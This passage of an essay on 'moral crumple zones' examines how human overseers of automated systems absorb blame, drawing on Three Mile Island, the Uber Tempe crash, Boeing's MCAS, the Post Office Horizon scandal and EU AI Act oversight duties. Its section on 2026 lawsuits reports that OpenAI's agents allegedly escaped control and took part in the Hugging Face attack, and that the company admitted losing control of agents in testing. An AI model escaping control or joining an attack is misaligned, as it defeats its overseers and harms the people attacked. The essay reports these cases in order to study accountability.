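*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system rather than the nearest human, and it can happen without anybody planning it.

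One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to conclude that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Readers heard much less about the control room's designers or the managers who had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

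Elish accepts that the operators made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. The presidential commission went further than the headlines and reported systemic problems at the plant, although it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish picked famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so her work can't show how common the pattern is.

Moral crumple zones can also form where auditing is thorough. American rules hold pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Inspectors watch airlines far more closely than anyone watches AI companies. More audits wouldn't stop pilots from taking the blame, because the law puts them in command.

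### What the law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act will create many more jobs like the recruiter's. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. Overseers are also meant to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For hiring tools, these duties begin in December 2027.

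As written, these articles would help the recruiter. If the retailer gave her no authority to overrule the tool, it would be breaking the law and would face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the retailer could easily write a job description that gives her full authority and then discipline her for slowing down recruitment. An inspector who read only the job description would find nothing wrong.

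In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies give officials a false sense of security about faulty software and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

Green would place the responsibility on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Few agencies could meet this standard for every minor tool. Green is more convincing on whether oversight works than on who takes the blame when it fails, because a survey of policies can't show what happens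 to an overseer after a failure.

Testing human oversight is easier than testing a model and doesn't require a degree in machine learning. An auditor could slip 50 good applications into the pile that the tool has rejected and count how many the recruiter catches. Airport security managers similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. If the recruiter catches only four, the auditor has shown that the safeguard fails, and nobody has yet had a chance to blame the recruiter for a real case. The auditor should report the result as a fact about the job rather than about the recruiter, or the retailer may replace her with someone who has the same 29 seconds.

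### Do people blame the human or the machine?

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-authors (2020) studied how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control. In five studies, Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup meant to correct the driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. In one type of story, the driver stayed on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into somebody. In the other, the driver headed towards a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. In the early studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how far each had caused the death.

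When only the backup made a mistake, people blamed it about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, the human came off worse. The table gives average scores from the first study, which had 786 participants, as Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, reported them:

| Main driver | Backup | Score for the human | Score for the machine |
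|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | – | About 68 each |

A machine that drives into a pedestrian scores about 11 points lower if its backup is a human instead of another machine, even though it did the same thing. A company could therefore benefit from assigning a person to watch its system, even if that person rarely prevents anything.

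The extra blame placed on the human varied widely, however. It was about 17 points in the first study and 11 in the fourth, in which 375 people read realistic newspaper articles. When Awad and colleagues repeated the fourth study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it fell to 2.6 points. Both groups read the same kind of articles, so the difference probably comes from the readers. People in 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human more on average, but a gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is unlikely to decide a court case.

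The human in these stories could also have saved the pedestrian by steering away. Elish writes about people who had little control, so the experiments measure a related bias, not the moral crumple zone itself.

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when the driver had also made a mistake. In August 2025, a Miami jury decided a case in which a Tesla killed a young woman while its Autopilot system was on and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. This is only one verdict, but the jury punished the company heavily even though it blamed the driver more.

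### The Uber test car

The driver of a self-driving test car had fared worse in the criminal courts. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

According to KQED, the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the crash but didn't slow down, and the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the software couldn't determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and that Uber had not designed it to allow for jaywalkers. By the time it recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to brake safely. The system also wasn't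 designed to warn the operator, Connecticut Public (2018) reported from the safety board's preliminary findings, and Uber was relying on Vasquez to notice the danger herself.

Vasquez was looking down until just before the impact. The police concluded she had been watching the television show *The Voice* on her phone. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's display and hadn't used either of her phones until she called 911.

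The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) rejected the operator's account. It found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It attributed Uber's failings to a poor safety culture, and also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight of test cars.

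Uber could have found the problem itself. Its cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. A second employee might have told Vasquez to put the phone away, but Uber had stopped assigning two people to each car. The company could cite its phone ban and the operator at the wheel when asked about safety, but it seldom checked whether these measures worked, and the state didn't check either.

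In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, and no one else was convicted.

The safety investigators looked beyond the operator, Vasquez, but prosecutors charged only her. This is partly because prosecutors have to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and it is much easier to prove that one woman was looking at her phone than that a company's poor safety culture was criminal. Vasquez is also an awkward example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job. Still, Uber had put her alone in a car that usually drove itself and should have expected her attention to wander.

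An outside inspector who watched ten hours of those recordings in 2017 might have caught operators using their phones. Uber might then have fired Vasquez or put the second employee back in the car. Either step might have saved Herzberg's life, and either would have been better for Vasquez than a criminal conviction.

### The Boeing pilot

Prosecutors had less success against Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His job included dealing with the FAA over how much training pilots would need. In October 2021 a grand jury charged him with fraud for allegedly hiding from the agency that Boeing had extended the MCAS flight-control software to low speeds. Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change and that prosecutors were making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him in less than two hours.

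Boeing had already settled for $2.5 billion in January 2021. In the settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and the Justice Department stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing and the prosecutors negotiated this account without the pilots. Forkner could contest it only because his case went to trial.

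His case doesn't fit the argument about unaudited compliance very well, because the FAA had its own engineers on the project. However, it delegated much of the checking, and those engineers never got a complete description of MCAS. Both the company and the prosecutors then settled on an explanation centred on the people who had been talking to the regulator.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal fits the argument better, although it did not involve AI. Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in 1999, followed rules written by programmers at Fujitsu, so its mistakes should have been easier to trace than those of a machine-learning model.

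Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch had less than that, the Post Office held the branch manager, or subpostmaster, responsible for the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters and branch staff of crimes such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office, which was the alleged victim, investigated and prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself.

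Subpostmasters had to declare their accounts correct before they could open for the next trading period. Suppose Horizon showed that a branch was £5,000 short when no money was missing. The subpostmaster could pay in £5,000 of her own, or she could sign a false statement that the cash was there and hope the error would correct itself. If she signed, prosecutors could charge her with false accounting without explaining where the £5,000 had gone. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

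The law of evidence made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon's faults, and helpline staff often told subpostmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble.

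In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more at once.

The Post Office did carry out many audits, which makes the case awkward for a simple version of the argument. Its auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If the two differed, they blamed the subpostmaster. They treated Horizon's figure as correct when somebody should have been checking it against the cash. In 2011 the Post Office's financial auditors, Ernst & Young, warned about weak controls over Fujitsu's access to the system, but the prosecutions continued.

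An audit can therefore increase the pressure on staff if the auditor assumes the system is right. For example, an auditor who counted each of the recruiter's disagreements with the hiring tool as a mistake would push her to approve everything.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The 2026 lawsuits over AI suggest that responsibility isn't shifting onto staff. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in names the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group as defendants, but no engineers. It also lists "Does 1–100", standard placeholders for defendants the state hasn't yet identified, so it could still add individuals. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and, in the weeks before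 the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

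In a separate case that advocacy groups brought in November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also names only organisations as defendants, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October, eight other states had sued OpenAI or announced that they would, over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users. Florida had sued earlier and did name an individual, but he was the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses Altman and the company of ignoring safety warnings and putting speed and profit first.

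The suits against OpenAI are weak evidence about how companies treat their staff. Very few outsiders had audited OpenAI's internal testing, so if missing audits always pushed blame onto staff, its engineers should have been in trouble. But the suits wouldn't necessarily show that, because an attorney general who wants a company to change its practices has to sue the company, and an engineer couldn't pay a penalty worth collecting. A civil suit also reveals little about who lost a promotion or a job. The cases have only begun, and one possible defence to California's allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies is that particular employees ignored them.

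Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack with no human operator in Vasquez's position, so there was no obvious person to blame. If Awad and colleagues are right that a human backup draws blame away from the machine, companies will get more of the blame as they remove those backups. The staff most at risk of being blamed are those a company keeps in that role to reassure regulators and customers.

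These suits differ from the Post Office cases most clearly in who chose the defendant. The Post Office needed Horizon to be reliable, and it chose the subpostmasters as defendants. California had no stake in OpenAI's reputation, but it depends on the company for evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but did not provide details of every incident.

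### When naming a person helps

British financial regulators hold individual managers responsible to stop executives from avoiding blame by saying that responsibility was shared. Since 2016, banks have had to give the regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules, the regulators can fine the manager in charge of that area, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

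One of the few cases about technology concerned the bank TSB. In April 2018 it moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. It had relied on a safeguard that nobody had properly tested, and the regulator blamed the executive who could have insisted on a test rather than the technicians who repaired the damage.

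Abarca's job gave him a budget, staff and the standing to argue for a delay, all of which the recruiter lacks. The same regime could still harm junior staff indirectly. A senior manager who must prove she took reasonable steps might ask everyone below her to sign a statement that their part of the system is safe. If she doesn't check those statements, she protects herself by shifting responsibility onto the people who signed them.

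Audits don't stop companies from blaming junior staff, either. Between 2011 and 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, though many of them had been trying to meet sales targets that their managers set. Federal examiners supervised the bank closely throughout, and a large accounting firm audited its books. The chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned in October 2016, years after the firings began, and a regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking in 2020.

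### What protects staff

Giving staff real power to stop the system would help most, because it brings their control closer to their responsibility. Besides a stop button, the recruiter needs to know that she can suspend the tool for an afternoon without losing her bonus. An auditor can check this by asking how often staff have suspended the tool and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has ever suspended a tool that handles 1,000 rejections a day, either the tool is extraordinarily good or the staff don't believe they are allowed to suspend it.

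Staff also need records that their employer can't quietly lose. A subpostmaster with a full log of every change to her branch's accounts, including Fujitsu's, could have challenged the shortfall. Article 26 of the AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for many disputes. If the software firm's March update caused the unfair rejections and the applicants sued in November, the retailer could lawfully have deleted the logs showing that the recruiter wasn't at fault. The records will sometimes count against staff, as the video of Vasquez did, but an honest employee is usually better off with them.

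Whistleblower law can help people before a failure. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job involves handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The EU's whistleblower rules are broader and now cover breaches of the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk duties begin, a recruiter in the EU will be able to report a sham oversight role as a breach of them. Many people who oversee automated systems are not ordinary employees. Most subpostmasters, for example, were self-employed and had little protection in a dispute with the Post Office.

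Finally, reviewers need a fair way to tell honest error from recklessness. Safety specialists call this a "just culture". EU aviation law defines it as one in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but still answer for gross negligence and deliberate violations. A useful test is whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. Almost any recruiter with 29 seconds per application would miss good candidates, so punishing this one would achieve nothing. The test is less clear for Vasquez, because many people would stop concentrating after hours in a car that drives itself, but fewer would start streaming a television show.

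### Would practitioner-led review protect staff or employers?

Engineers who review other engineers will often apply that check well, because they know what a reasonable person would have noticed in a log at two in the morning. If the engineer who let the March update stand had made an understandable mistake, the reviewers would probably say so. This gives them an advantage over a prosecutor or a committee of politicians.

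The recruiter can expect less from these reviewers, because she isn't an engineer and nobody on the panel has done her job. Reviewers from software companies might sincerely conclude that the model worked as designed and that the user failed to supervise it. That conclusion would protect the engineer, the software firm and the panel's own professional habits, while leaving the blame with the recruiter, who had the least control.

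Much also depends on whom the reviewers represent. The members of SAFE, the industry's plan for sharing reports of AI incidents, are organisations that choose which staff take part, and an engineer who criticises her managers has to go back to work for them. Confidential reports would protect her from the public, but not necessarily from her employer, which writes them. A company could also tell other members in confidence that an employee had ignored procedure, and that employee might never see the accusation.

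Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt avoided blaming individual engineers in their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. They concentrated on what the agents did, and their terms of reference excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. This spared managers as well as engineers, which shows that a review can protect staff from blame and still benefit their employer most.

In aviation, the pilots' union can be a party to an NTSB investigation, just as the manufacturer can. The union is biased, but everyone involved knows what its bias is. An AI review could likewise let operators and engineers choose a representative whom their employer doesn't pay. It should also show a draft to anyone whose conduct it criticises and let them answer before publication, which Forkner could not do when Boeing settled. If the report names an operator's mistake as a cause, the reviewers should have to say who designed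 the job, who knew that people were struggling with it, and whether anyone had ever tested the safeguard that the operator was supposed to provide.
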